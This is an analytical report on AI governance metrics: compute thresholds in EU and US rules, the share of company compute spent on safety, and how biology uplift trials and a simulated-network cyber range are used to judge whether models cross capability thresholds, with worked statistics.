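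| Assumed yearly factor | FLOP needed for the same capability in 2026 | 2023 equivalent of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP spent in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 2.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 5 | 8 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> |

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, it is 27 times lower after three years. Chips also become more cost-effective, and Heim and Koessler cite a doubling of computation per dollar every 2.1 years. Together, the two trends would cut the cost of a $7 million training run to a little under $100,000 over those three years. A compute limit that once applied only to well-funded companies would then not cover an equally capable model that a small research group could afford to train.

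Meanwhile, the largest training runs keep growing. If they grow fourfold a year, they are 64 times larger after three years, and a model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP that was once near the frontier is now far behind it. A fixed compute limit therefore misses more models with the abilities that first worried lawmakers, and it also flags more models that are no longer remarkable. Lowering the limit would catch more of the missed models but flag even more unremarkable ones, and raising it would do the reverse.

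*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* estimates that about 30 publicly available models were above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in April 2025, and two were above 10<sup>26</sup>. Its median forecasts for the end of 2028 are 165 and 81, with 90% ranges of 103–306 and 45–148. The forecast extends trends from 2017 to 2023. Because its database includes only notable models, it probably undercounts models well below the frontier. The uncertainty is also large. Erben and colleagues projected the number of models above 10<sup>25</sup> for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their ranges together spanned 25 to 2,007.

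A limit tied to the largest training run so far would keep the number of models it covers steadier. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts a median of 14–16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run. But a relative limit would flag the leading models even if all of them were harmless, and a dangerous model could drop out of scope because larger ones had been trained. Erben and colleagues add that developers would find it harder to plan, and that leading developers could influence the limit through what they disclose. They recommended raising the European limit to 10<sup>26</sup> and reviewing it twice a year.

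### False alarms and misses at the legal limits

Nobody can count these errors directly, because nobody has established which models are dangerous. The AI Act offers a substitute by targeting models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Erben and colleagues suggest that compute limits should identify the top 10 to 20 models.

By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models with an estimated training compute of at least 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. If the target is the top 20 models, at least 13 of the 33 (39%) are false alarms. If the target is the top ten, at least 23 (70%) are. Epoch AI could not rule out another 22 models, and if all of them also reached the threshold, these shares would rise to 64% and 82%. The 33 include GPT-4 and Inflection-2, both from 2023, and three video generators.

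There were probably some misses as well. Epoch AI thought OpenAI's small reasoning models, o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini, were likely under 10<sup>25</sup>. Any of them that belonged in the top 20 would be a miss and would add one false alarm among the 33.

The 10<sup>26</sup> limit would have had the opposite problem. Only two of the 33 models had central estimates above it, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and Epoch AI labelled the second estimate speculative. If only those two exceeded the limit, it would have missed at least eight of the top ten models and 18 of the top 20. More models may have exceeded it, because Epoch AI gave no figure for eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Erben and colleagues' advice to move to 10<sup>26</sup> therefore depended on training runs continuing to grow, and would have left some top models uncovered if the EU had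 followed it immediately.

All these rates depend on uncertain estimates of training compute. Where developers withheld the details, Epoch AI often estimated compute from benchmark scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2. When it tested the method on models with known compute, it wrongly placed two of them above the European limit, estimating 2.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> and 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> when the true figures were 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> and 7.9 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The list also can't be used to test whether compute predicts capability, because Epoch AI assumed that it does when estimating compute for several of the models.

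The burden on regulators looks lighter when counted by company rather than by model. According to *AI Act Documents*, the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice assumes that about 5 to 15 providers will have systemic-risk obligations. The 33 models came from a dozen developers. A regulator's workload may depend less on the number of models than on whether it must examine each one separately.

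### Small biological models

General compute limits are very likely to miss specialised models. Biological AI tools, such as those that predict protein structure, need roughly a hundredth of the training compute that general-purpose models need, according to Heim and Koessler. Epoch AI looked for biology models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and found none. If one of these tools were dangerous, neither the European nor the American limit would flag it.

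President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, since revoked, set a separate reporting threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> operations for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as protein sequences. Within a year, the model xTrimoPGLM had exceeded the threshold by a factor of six, and many others were within a factor of ten of it. Hooker writes that these models did not appear to be notably riskier than earlier ones. If so, the threshold would produce false alarms.

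The lower compute limit for models trained mainly on biological sequences was also easy to avoid. A developer could keep those sequences below half of the training data, and the general limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a thousand times higher, would apply instead. Hooker names two existing models, Galactica-120B and Llama-molinst-protein-7b, that can work with biological sequences but weren't trained mainly on them.

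Heim and Koessler are themselves unsure whether compute limits make sense for AI tools used in biology. Researchers have not established good scaling laws for these tools, and data quality affects their performance much more than compute does. Many laboratories could also afford the compute. There is therefore little case for using compute as a filter here, because it has no firm link to capability and its price does not keep small developers out of scope.

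### Effective compute in company frameworks

AI companies have tried to keep compute figures useful by adjusting them for better algorithms. *Effective compute* is the amount of compute needed to match a model's performance using older methods. If a developer uses 2.5 times as much compute as it did for its previous model, and its methods are 1.6 times as efficient, its effective compute has risen fourfold.

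Early versions of the frameworks at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind tied new capability tests to fixed multiples of effective compute. The companies used this measure to decide when a model had changed enough to need testing again. Heim and Koessler consider this the most suitable use of effective compute for now, because a company has the records and tools to estimate it. They advise regulators not to use the measure.

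The main reservation about effective compute is that it is only as informative as the performance measure used to calculate it. If a company uses loss, effective compute tracks risk no better than ordinary training compute. If the company uses a benchmark, effective compute has all the weaknesses of that benchmark, including sudden jumps. The same upgrade might count as a twofold increase on one measure and a tenfold increase on another, so a company that retests after every fourfold increase would have to retest under the second measure but not the first. Researchers have not agreed on which measure to use, or on whether to apply it before or after fine-tuning.

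A testing schedule also needs a margin, because a model can gain a dangerous ability between tests. Anthropic set a safety buffer of six times effective compute. To know whether that is wide enough, it has to predict what a model could do with six times the effective compute of the one it just tested. Anthropic later said it could not make such predictions with confidence using its techniques. Hooker raised the same difficulty about legal limits, and Anthropic faced it even with full access to its own models and training records.

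## What does the share of compute spent on safety work show?

A compute-allocation figure covers a whole company, unlike training compute, which is measured for a single model. Anthropic's 6% estimate for safety work covers one week in July 2026. The company published it days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown, or "pacing", of the most advanced AI.

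Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic gave two reasons for tracking compute. The first is that the division of compute shows where developers are focusing their efforts and how that changes over time. The second is that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process", which would make it useful in a pacing agreement. Even if the 6% figure were fully verified, it would not show how much protection the safety work provides.

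### What the 6% counts

The denominator of Anthropic's figure leaves out the computing that serves customers. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic also left out of the numerator any work that makes models both safer and more capable, and the compute that runs its safety classifiers, which are AI models that screen for misuse. Anthropic therefore calls the estimate conservative.

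It also warned that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model, so the share does not directly measure the company's effort on safety. It described the measurements as prototypes. Comparing companies would require a common method and independent verification. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access to its internal data.

Anthropic published a 12% figure alongside the 6%, but news reports disagree about what it measures. EconoTimes describes it as the share of research compute used by AI-driven research. IT之家 describes it as the share of AI-driven research compute spent on safety, which would mean that safety gets twice as large a share when AI does the research. The first reading fits better with Anthropic's discussion of limiting the share of compute available to AI research agents.

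If that reading is right, the number is still a poor measure of how much of the research AI does, because an agent can write and debug code all day using far less compute than one large training run. Anthropic separately estimated that its Claude models "led" about 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

Converting the 6% to a share of all compute requires knowing how much compute goes to research. The economist Li Gan (2026) estimates in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that paying customers account for no more than 27–38% of Anthropic's compute spending. That leaves at least 62–73% for everything else, including research and the company's own use of its models. If research takes 70% of all compute, safety work's 6% of research compute is 4.2% of the total.

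Suppose a company has 100 units of compute. It uses 70 for research, including 4.2 for safety research. Another 4.2 units go to a project that trains models to follow complicated instructions more faithfully. This project could count as safety work, because a model that misunderstands instructions can do damage, or as capability work, because customers will pay for the improvement. Safety classifiers use 4 units outside the research budget.

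| What the company counts as safety | Compared with | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research (4.2 units) | All compute (100) | 4.2% |
| Safety research (4.2) | Research compute (70) | 6% |
| Safety research and the project (8.4) | Research compute (70) | 12% |
| Safety research, the project and the classifiers (12.4) | All compute (100) | 12.4% |

The work is the same in every row, but reclassifying one project doubles the share of the company's research compute counted as safety work. An auditor with perfect records could not say that either classification was false.

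### Two figures of 20%

OpenAI has published two figures that look much larger than Anthropic's. In 2023 it pledged to dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured by then to superintelligence alignment over four years. This research aims to ensure that AI systems far more capable than people act as their developers intend. OpenAI dissolved the team responsible in May 2024, after both of its leaders had left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received close to 20%.

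Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge in full, the promised compute would have been a shrinking share of the company's total, because the pledge covered only compute secured by 2023. Suppose OpenAI's computing capacity doubled every year and the team received a fifth of the 2023 capacity each year. The team's share would be 20% in the first year, 10% in the second, 5% in the third and 2.5% in the fourth, or about 5% of the total over all four years.

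The other figure dates from August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a new system to monitor its riskiest work. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that the system adds about 20% to the compute used by the work it covers, and that OpenAI said it would not bill customers for the extra compute. If the monitored work made up 30% of the company's compute, the monitoring would add about 6% to the total.

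| Figure | Compute counted | Compared with | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 6% | Safety research, without dual-purpose work or classifiers | Research and development compute | One week in July 2026 |
| OpenAI's pledge of 20% | Research on aligning superintelligence | Compute secured by 2023 | Four years |
| OpenAI's overhead of 20% | Monitoring of risky work | Compute cost of the monitored work | From August 2026 |

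Monitoring uses existing protections, whereas alignment research is meant to produce new ones, so monitoring is closer to the classifiers that Anthropic left out than to the research it counted. A higher overhead also doesn't necessarily mean more safety. If OpenAI's engineers built a monitor that caught as much with half the compute, the overhead would fall to 10% with no loss of safety.

For two weeks, OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models intended for release, while it strengthened and attacked its own research systems. A pause like that can raise a company's safety share even if the company does no extra safety work. If the hypothetical company above stopped 28 units of capability research and left the chips idle, its 4.2 units of safety research would rise from 6% of research compute to 10%. A slowdown may well reduce risk, but the higher share would not mean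 that the company was doing more safety research. Since Anthropic's estimate covers only one week, the start or end of a large training run could have lowered or raised it without any change in safety work.

### From effort to protection

The share of compute spent on safety work measures an input. Treating it as a measure of protection assumes that more compute produces more useful safety research, that the company applies what it learns, and that the danger has not grown faster than the protection. Any of these assumptions can fail without changing the share. A company might devote a large share of its compute to tests and then release the model regardless of the results. Another might get better results from a small team that reads model transcripts closely and uses little compute.

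Extra compute may also bring diminishing returns. Gan assumes that half of what a company learns about safety requires no dedicated compute, since it can learn from studying the models it already runs. He assumes that the other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute. With 5% as the starting point, that gives:

speed of safety learning = ½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

Under Gan's formula, doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth. Gan chose the formula for his model and did not estimate it from data, but it does show that a company that doubles its safety share may make much less than twice the progress on safety.

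The share also doesn't measure growth in total compute. According to Gan, Anthropic's compute spending doubled about every six months between mid-2025 and mid-2026. If the hypothetical company's compute grew that fast and the company divided it in the same proportions, it would have 400 units after a year. Safety research would grow from 4.2 units to 16.8 and the rest of its research from 65.8 units to 263.2, but the company would still report 6%.

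Whether it would be safer depends on what the extra compute achieves in safety research and in capability research. Research progress is often modelled as proportional to labour<sup>0.55</sup> × research compute<sup>0.45</sup>. In this model, quadrupling compute while labour stays the same makes progress about 87% faster. Tadepalli (2026) uses this formula in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* to argue that AI itself caused less than half of the past year's speedup at Anthropic, compared with the 80% he cites from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). If he is right about the importance of compute, the absolute amount spent on capability research is a more useful warning sign than the share spent on safety.

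### What counts as capabilities work

Proposals for pacing AI development therefore focus on the compute that advances capabilities. The think tank IFP proposes identifying the kinds of automated AI research likely to pose severe risks. Once such research passes a threshold, policymakers would encourage companies to move resources from it either to safety and society's resilience or to wider use of existing AI.

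Safety's share of a company's compute may not rise much even when the company drastically slows its capabilities research. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give a hypothetical example in which capabilities research falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%. Most of the freed compute goes to customers, whose share rises to 51%. Outsiders would need to know the capabilities share to see the slowdown, and someone has to define what counts as capabilities research.

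Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose a definition in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* that is meant to meet three conditions. First, restricting capabilities activities should substantially slow AI progress. Second, the restriction should still do so if companies rearrange or relabel their work to escape it. Third, reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify a given activity, even if they disagree about how much it helps.

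Counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would meet all three. Westover and Sheffield choose a narrower definition because it lets companies use their remaining compute to improve safety and allows outside access to models, which spreads both power and information about what the models can do. They would exempt "narrow" safety work and "narrow" product development, but would consider dropping either exemption if it made the definition too hard to apply.

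Within those limits, they would much rather classify harmless work as capabilities than exempt work that speeds up AI progress. This makes sense for a cap on capabilities compute, because companies would have a strong incentive to move their research into any exempt category that was too broad. The drawback is that some useful safety research would have to compete with model training for the capped compute.

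Dean and Larsen similarly count compute as capabilities if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. Under this rule, the instruction-following project in the example above would almost certainly count as capabilities, so the company's safety share would be 6% instead of 12%. Dean and Larsen worry that companies will misclassify work even without meaning to deceive, and they would have outside auditors check the figures against detailed logs.

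Over-counting capabilities work makes the capabilities share more dependable as an upper limit, but it makes the safety share less informative about effort. The bias also varies between companies. One developer might concentrate on interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, and keep most of that work separate from capabilities work. Another might try to make models safer through better training methods, which also make them more useful. The second developer would report a lower safety share even if its methods prevented more harm. If the public judged developers by their safety share, developers would have a reason to avoid safety research with commercial benefits, which is the kind they would otherwise be most willing to fund.

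Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that use little compute as negligible. That is reasonable for a rule that restricts compute, since misclassifying a tiny project barely changes the total. But a small experiment can lead to a much better training method, and a small safety test can reveal a serious fault, without noticeably changing an allocation figure.

### Who should pay for more safety compute?

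A company that spends more compute on safety has to take it from either customers or capability research. Gan's model compares these two options. It covers a single company over 18 months, from the point where AI can automate coding to the point where AI outperforms the best human experts. At the start, 50% of compute goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Total compute doubles every six months.

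The danger in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. At any moment the risk is:

hazard = (danger per month + danger per step × speed of progress) × e<sup>−safety knowledge</sup>

The danger per month arises because a model in use has repeated chances to cause a catastrophe. The danger per step comes from training stronger models, however quickly that happens. Safety knowledge reduces both dangers, so gaining it earlier reduces them for longer.

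Moving compute from customers to safety work leaves the pace of capability research unchanged but gives customers less service. Moving it from capability research slows progress, which gives safety researchers longer to learn before each new level of capability arrives. However, people also live longer with the dangers of each level and wait longer for better services. Because total compute keeps growing, halving the capability research share postpones the end of the period by only 4.1 months.

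Whether safety compute should come from customers or capability research depends mainly on what happens to the capability research compute afterwards. Gan finds that it should come only from customers if they will receive more than about 63.5% of all compute once the period ends. Below that, some should come from capability research too. If customers can immediately use all the compute freed from capability research, their share rises to 95%, and they lose a lot from any delay. If they can't use any of it, their share stays at 45%, and they lose much less.

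In the main scenario, customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received over the 18 months. That frees enough compute to raise the safety share from 5% to a constant 14.8% throughout the period. Using more of the safety compute early works better, and lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%.

These probabilities are either assumed or calculated from assumptions. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and says that the results are not estimates of real risk. He also ran the model with a starting risk of 25%, and the same sacrifice by customers lowered it to 14%, compared with 51% when the starting risk was 75%. The hazard fell by nearly half in both cases, but the remaining risk was very different, so knowing how a company divides its compute is not enough to work out the risk, even inside the model.

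Gan's answer about whether compute for safety work should come from paying customers or capability research also depends on the allocation figures. The answer switches to capability research if that research starts with more than about 64% of compute, because slowing it then loses less time. Gan cites company accounts in which at least 73% of one developer's compute spending is for uses other than serving paying customers, and concludes that taking compute from capability research would lose less time there. That conclusion seems too confident, because some of the 73% must go to safety research and internal use. His upper figure of 38% for Anthropic's paying customers would also leave only 62% for everything else, just below the 64% threshold.

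In the model, Gan assumes that a regulator can see how the company uses its compute and can enforce the division. Gan finds that committing to fixed shares before anyone knows how well safety research works has little downside, unless safety work also advances capabilities. If it does, the regulator cannot tell in advance which divisions of compute are acceptable.

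## Can tests establish that a model has crossed a capability threshold?

Capability thresholds avoid one weakness of compute figures, because developers test what a model can do instead of inferring it from the amount of compute they used. But developers define these thresholds in words, so somebody has to decide which tests measure the capability described and what score counts as crossing the threshold. Those decisions can affect the result as much as the model's performance does.

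### How three companies word their thresholds

The wording in the table comes from the framework versions Anthropic published in July 2026, Google in April 2026 and OpenAI in April 2025. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026. *Uplift*, a word Google uses, means how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than without it.

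| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, lower | Can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons with catastrophic potential | Gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats | Gives "low to medium resourced actors" uplift that adds expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Biology, upper | Can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" needed for novel weapons | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a threat without human intervention | None |
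| Cyber, lower | None | Automates whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or the discovery and exploitation of relevant flaws | Gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Cyber, upper | None | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or attacks hardened targets in new ways given only a goal | None |
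| AI research, lower | None | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would have in 2024 | AI progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
| AI research, upper | Could replace all research staff at up to five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed | Is a superhuman research scientist, or cuts the time for a new model generation to a fifth for several months | Could replace any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at similar cost |

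The three lower biology thresholds describe different people, although they look similar. Anthropic and OpenAI specify what the user knows, while Google specifies what resources the user has. A wealthy beginner or a poor specialist could therefore meet one definition but not another.

The companies also use different baselines to judge how much help a model provides. OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021, and Google compares it with a world without generative AI. Anthropic gives no date for its lower threshold, but its upper one uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023. If a 2023 chatbot could already explain a step in making a weapon, a new model that explains it equally well provides no uplift by Anthropic's upper baseline, but it could still do so by OpenAI's and Google's.

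OpenAI defines its cyberattack thresholds by what a model can do, whereas Google also requires additional expected harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same model could therefore reach OpenAI's lower threshold but not Google's. Testing the model alone can't show whether it meets Google's threshold, because expected harm also depends on how people use the model.

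### From a phrase to a verdict

OpenAI's procedure for biology shows how a company gets from words to a decision:

phrase → harmful scenario → tests → indicative score → result → verdict

OpenAI starts with the phrase about helping novices, works out how someone might make a biological weapon, and divides the process into five stages, from the initial idea to the release of the agent. Domain experts write tests of the sensitive information needed at each stage. For its automated tests, OpenAI chooses an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score that suggests the model may have crossed the capability threshold.

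The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, then reviews the results. It can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an investigation by outside experts. Because its decision also draws on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", another laboratory could run the same tests on the same model, get the same scores and reach a different verdict.

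Before anyone runs a test, experts must also judge which questions represent the difficult parts of making a weapon, and OpenAI must decide what score is worrying. If a model stays below every indicative threshold, the committee may end the assessment without further study. So if OpenAI sets one of those scores too high, it can miss a model that has crossed the capability threshold and never collect the stronger evidence that might have revealed the mistake.

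In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on prespecified tests, partly because such tests could miss new dangers, and began requiring an argument that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold. This lets the company use better tests as they appear, but makes it harder for outsiders to know in advance which results would lead it to decide that a model is too close to a threshold.

A verdict can also reflect the limits of the evidence more than the model's capabilities. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its upcoming model, Astra, had reached the upper cyber threshold. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert opinion. After more testing, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model did meet the threshold.

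Failing to rule out a capability is a much weaker finding than demonstrating it. OpenAI had also treated GPT-5 as reaching the lower biology threshold in 2025 while acknowledging that it had no "definitive evidence", according to Anterola and colleagues. Such caution is sensible when missing a dangerous capability could be disastrous and a false alarm leads to some unnecessary safeguards. But it means that a public list of models treated as "High" includes both models with strong evidence of dangerous ability and models for which nobody could rule it out.

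Whether a model has crossed a threshold can depend on how the threshold's wording is interpreted. In April 2026, Anthropic's upper biology threshold still referred to models that could "significantly help" well-supported groups make weapons capable of far more harm than past catastrophes. Anthropic acknowledged that, if this wording was taken at face value, Claude Opus 4.7 and "many models already" gave significant help. It rejected this "very literal reading" because the reading did not match the risk the company had in mind, and stated that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold.

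The following month, Anthropic replaced "significant help" with a clearer threshold. A model now reaches it if a team with millions of dollars and recent graduates of top doctoral programmes could use the model to do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Nobody can test this directly without having people develop a weapon, so evaluators have to use harmless substitute tasks and argue that success on them would carry over to weapons development.

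### The zone of ambiguity

In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" around its biology threshold. Its models had passed most of the tests it could run quickly and easily, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests was not enough to make a strong case that the risk was high.

A quick test usually covers something that is necessary for an attack but not sufficient. A model that knows little about viruses can't guide someone through making one, but a model that knows a lot about them may still be unable to help a beginner carry out the laboratory work.

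Suppose evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. A dangerous model would pass the test 99% of the time, and a harmless but knowledgeable one would pass 90% of the time. After a pass, the chance that the model is dangerous is:

(0.20 × 0.99) ÷ (0.20 × 0.99 + 0.80 × 0.90) ≈ 22%

Passing the test barely changed the estimate, though failing it would have lowered the estimate to about 2%. The test stopped being useful once nearly all models passed it.

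Other tests are harder, but each covers only part of the task. Anterola and colleagues compared the main candidates:

| Test | What it covers | Result or status |
|---|---|---|
| Long written questions about biological threats | Planning | Models are at or near the top score |
| ProtocolQA | Finding faults in laboratory protocols | Models are approaching the top score |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical laboratory knowledge | GPT-5.5 about 52%; human experts about 22% |
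| TroubleshootingBench | Practical knowledge for later laboratory stages | Still difficult, but only OpenAI has used it |
| Biological sequence design | An early sign of ability to design novel agents | Mythos Preview above the 75th percentile of human participants |

GPT-5.5 scored more than twice as high as the experts on the virology test. That is strong evidence that it has the knowledge the test covers, but answering questions about a failed experiment is different from getting the experiment to work. None of these tests specifically covers delivering an agent to its victims, and Anterola and colleagues found no agreed AI test for that stage or for turning the agent into a usable weapon.

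A wet-lab trial, in which people do real laboratory work, comes closer to measuring the ability that matters. Anthropic supported an extensive one but reported that the results remained ambiguous, especially because more powerful models are available by the time such long studies end. A five-month trial that started with Claude Opus 4.5 in late November 2025 would have ended after the release of both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

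The delay matters more when a trial finds that an older model didn't help people, because that result is only weak evidence that a stronger successor wouldn't help either. If the older model helped substantially, its successor probably would too, so the finding remains a useful warning.

### What the uplift trials measured

An uplift trial asks people to work on a task with and without help from a model, then compares their results. One common measure is:

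uplift = average score with the model ÷ average score without it

In 2024 the research organisation RAND ran an exercise in which teams planned biological attacks, some with access to only the internet and others with access to a language model as well. RAND found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were. It judged whole plans, so the result did not show which parts of the work a model might make easier.

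Anthropic's expert trials of 2025 and 2026 scored the protocols that participants produced. They took place only in the laboratory's own setting, and outsiders cannot replicate them. Anterola and colleagues bring together the results with those of other evaluations from the same period:

| Model | Release | Reported finding |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.82 times the score without the model |
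| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 1.97 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5, with more critical errors |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | "Modest" biological uplift |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | No single plan judged both highly uplifted and likely to succeed |

Anthropic had decided in advance that a ratio of 2 would be a warning sign, so Opus 4.5 fell just short. But the trials were small and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals. Suppose each group had ten people and the standard deviation of the scores was half the group's average. The approximate 95% interval for a ratio of 1.97 would be:

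1.97 × e<sup>±1.96 × √(0.5² ÷ 10 + 0.5² ÷ 10)</sup> ≈ 1.3 to 3.1

The interval for 1.82 would be about 1.2 to 2.8. With results this uncertain, neither model is clearly below 2, and both the apparent rise between them and the decline with Opus 4.6 could be chance. Under the same assumptions, two trials would each need about 600 people per group for a difference between 1.82 and 1.97 to be barely statistically significant.

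The ratio also doesn't show how well people did in absolute terms. A group that improves from 5% to 10% has the same uplift as one that improves from 45% to 90%, but the first group still gets most of the work wrong. A pass mark of 2 therefore needs a minimum level of performance alongside it, and the phrase "significantly help" doesn't determine either number.

These trials are still more relevant than quick question-and-answer tests, because they include the person the model is supposed to help. Their main weakness is that developers have not agreed on a common task, scoring system or comparison group. As a result, OpenAI's "modest" result and Anthropic's 1.97 may describe similar amounts of help or very different ones.

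### Ten attempts at a 32-step attack

Cyber tests have an advantage over biology tests because evaluators can safely let a model attack a simulated network. A 2026 study by Folkerts and colleagues used a "cyber range", a controlled copy of a corporate network that an AI agent has to complete 32 steps to take over. The agent carries out the steps itself, so the result doesn't depend on someone judging a written plan.

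Anterola and colleagues collected the results below. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, except GPT-4o, whose average comes from runs limited to 10 million. The intervals are calculated from the number of completed attacks.

| Model | Average steps | Attacks completed | Exact 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.7 | 0 of 10 | 0 to 0.31 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 | 0 of 15 | 0 to 0.22 |
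| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 0 to 0.31 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | about 11 | 0 of 10 | 0 to 0.31 |
| GPT-5.5 | 22 | 2 of 10 | 0.03 to 0.56 |
| Mythos Preview | 22 | 6 of 10 | 0.26 to 0.88 |

An exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval gives the range of success rates that remain plausible after a small number of attempts. GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts. At the success rate marking the lower end of its interval, the chance of two or more successes in ten is 2.5%. At the upper end, the chance of two or fewer is 2.5%. The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and share the same success rate.

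GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview can clearly complete the attack on this network. Mythos succeeded six times and GPT-5.5 twice, but this is weak evidence that Mythos is better, because two equally good models would differ by at least this much in about 17% of such comparisons. In an earlier evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos completed only 3 of 10 attempts, which gives a confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.65 for its success rate. The evidence that Mythos is better than Opus 4.6, which never completed the attack, is much stronger, because a gap of six successes to zero would appear only about 1% of the time between equally good models.

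#### What zero successes can rule out

Anterola and colleagues list success rates of "< 0.05" for the three 2025 and 2026 models that never completed the attack. That does not follow from 10 or 15 failures. If a model's true success rate is p, its chance of failing ten times in a row is:

(1 − p)<sup>10</sup>

A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts has about a 60% chance of failing all ten, and one that succeeds on 20% still has about an 11% chance. Evaluators would need 72 straight failures to bring the upper end of the exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate below 5%.

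The average number of steps gives more information about models that never finish. Neither Opus 4.5 nor Opus 4.6 completed an attack, but Opus 4.6 got about five steps further. An evaluator who recorded only complete successes would have missed that progress just before GPT-5.5 and Mythos began finishing the sequence. Step counts are not enough either, since GPT-5.5 and Mythos have the same average but completed different numbers of attacks.

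#### A trigger that one success can set off

Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum threshold based on this range. A model would trigger stronger safeguards if the lower end of its exact interval was above zero. They intend the interval to keep the decision from depending on one lucky attempt. Evaluators would fix the number of attempts, the token budget and the software around the model in advance.

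The interval doesn't do that. For one success in n attempts, its lower end is:

1 − 0.975<sup>1/n</sup>

This is above zero however many attempts the model makes. It is about 0.0025 for 1 success in 10 attempts and about 0.000025 for 1 in 1,000. The proposed rule is therefore equivalent to "the model succeeded at least once".

One argument for such a rule is that a single success proves the model can complete the attack, if the test works properly. Anterola and colleagues also want to avoid arguments about whether 5% or some other rate should count. But the rule's sensitivity depends largely on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 10% chance of triggering the rule in ten attempts and a 63% chance in 100.

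Requiring the lower end of the interval to be above 0.05 would protect against a single lucky success, because a model would need at least three successes in ten attempts. Mythos, with six, would meet that requirement, but GPT-5.5, with two, would not. Whether this rule is better depends on what happens when a model meets it. A single success seems a reasonable trigger for closer study, but a company might want stronger evidence before keeping a useful model from the public.

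#### More tokens and other networks

A token budget limits how much text a model can process in one attempt. Folkerts and colleagues found that performance rose by roughly the same amount each time this budget increased tenfold, with no sign of levelling off. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%.

Suppose raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens took a model from about 10 steps to 16. The same gain from another tenfold increase would take it to about 22, the average that GPT-5.5 reached with 100 million. A developer could therefore report that the model failed at 100 million tokens, while an attacker who paid for a billion might get much further. A threshold needs a stated budget for others to repeat the test, but an attacker may use a larger one.

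More attempts on the same network also can't show how a model would perform on other networks. The intervals describe chance variation between attempts on one range, where the evaluators gave every model the same entry point. OpenAI's upper cyber threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems". To test statistically whether a model has crossed it, evaluators would need to run repeated attacks on each of a sample of different systems with realistic defences.

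However clear the evidence, a company can formally conclude that a model has crossed a capability threshold only if it has set one for that capability. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as having reached its lower cyber threshold, and introduced safeguards and a restricted-access programme. Mythos performed at least as well on the range, but Anthropic has no cyber threshold. Its capability thresholds didn't require whatever precautions it took with Mythos.

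### Saturated tests and weak elicitation

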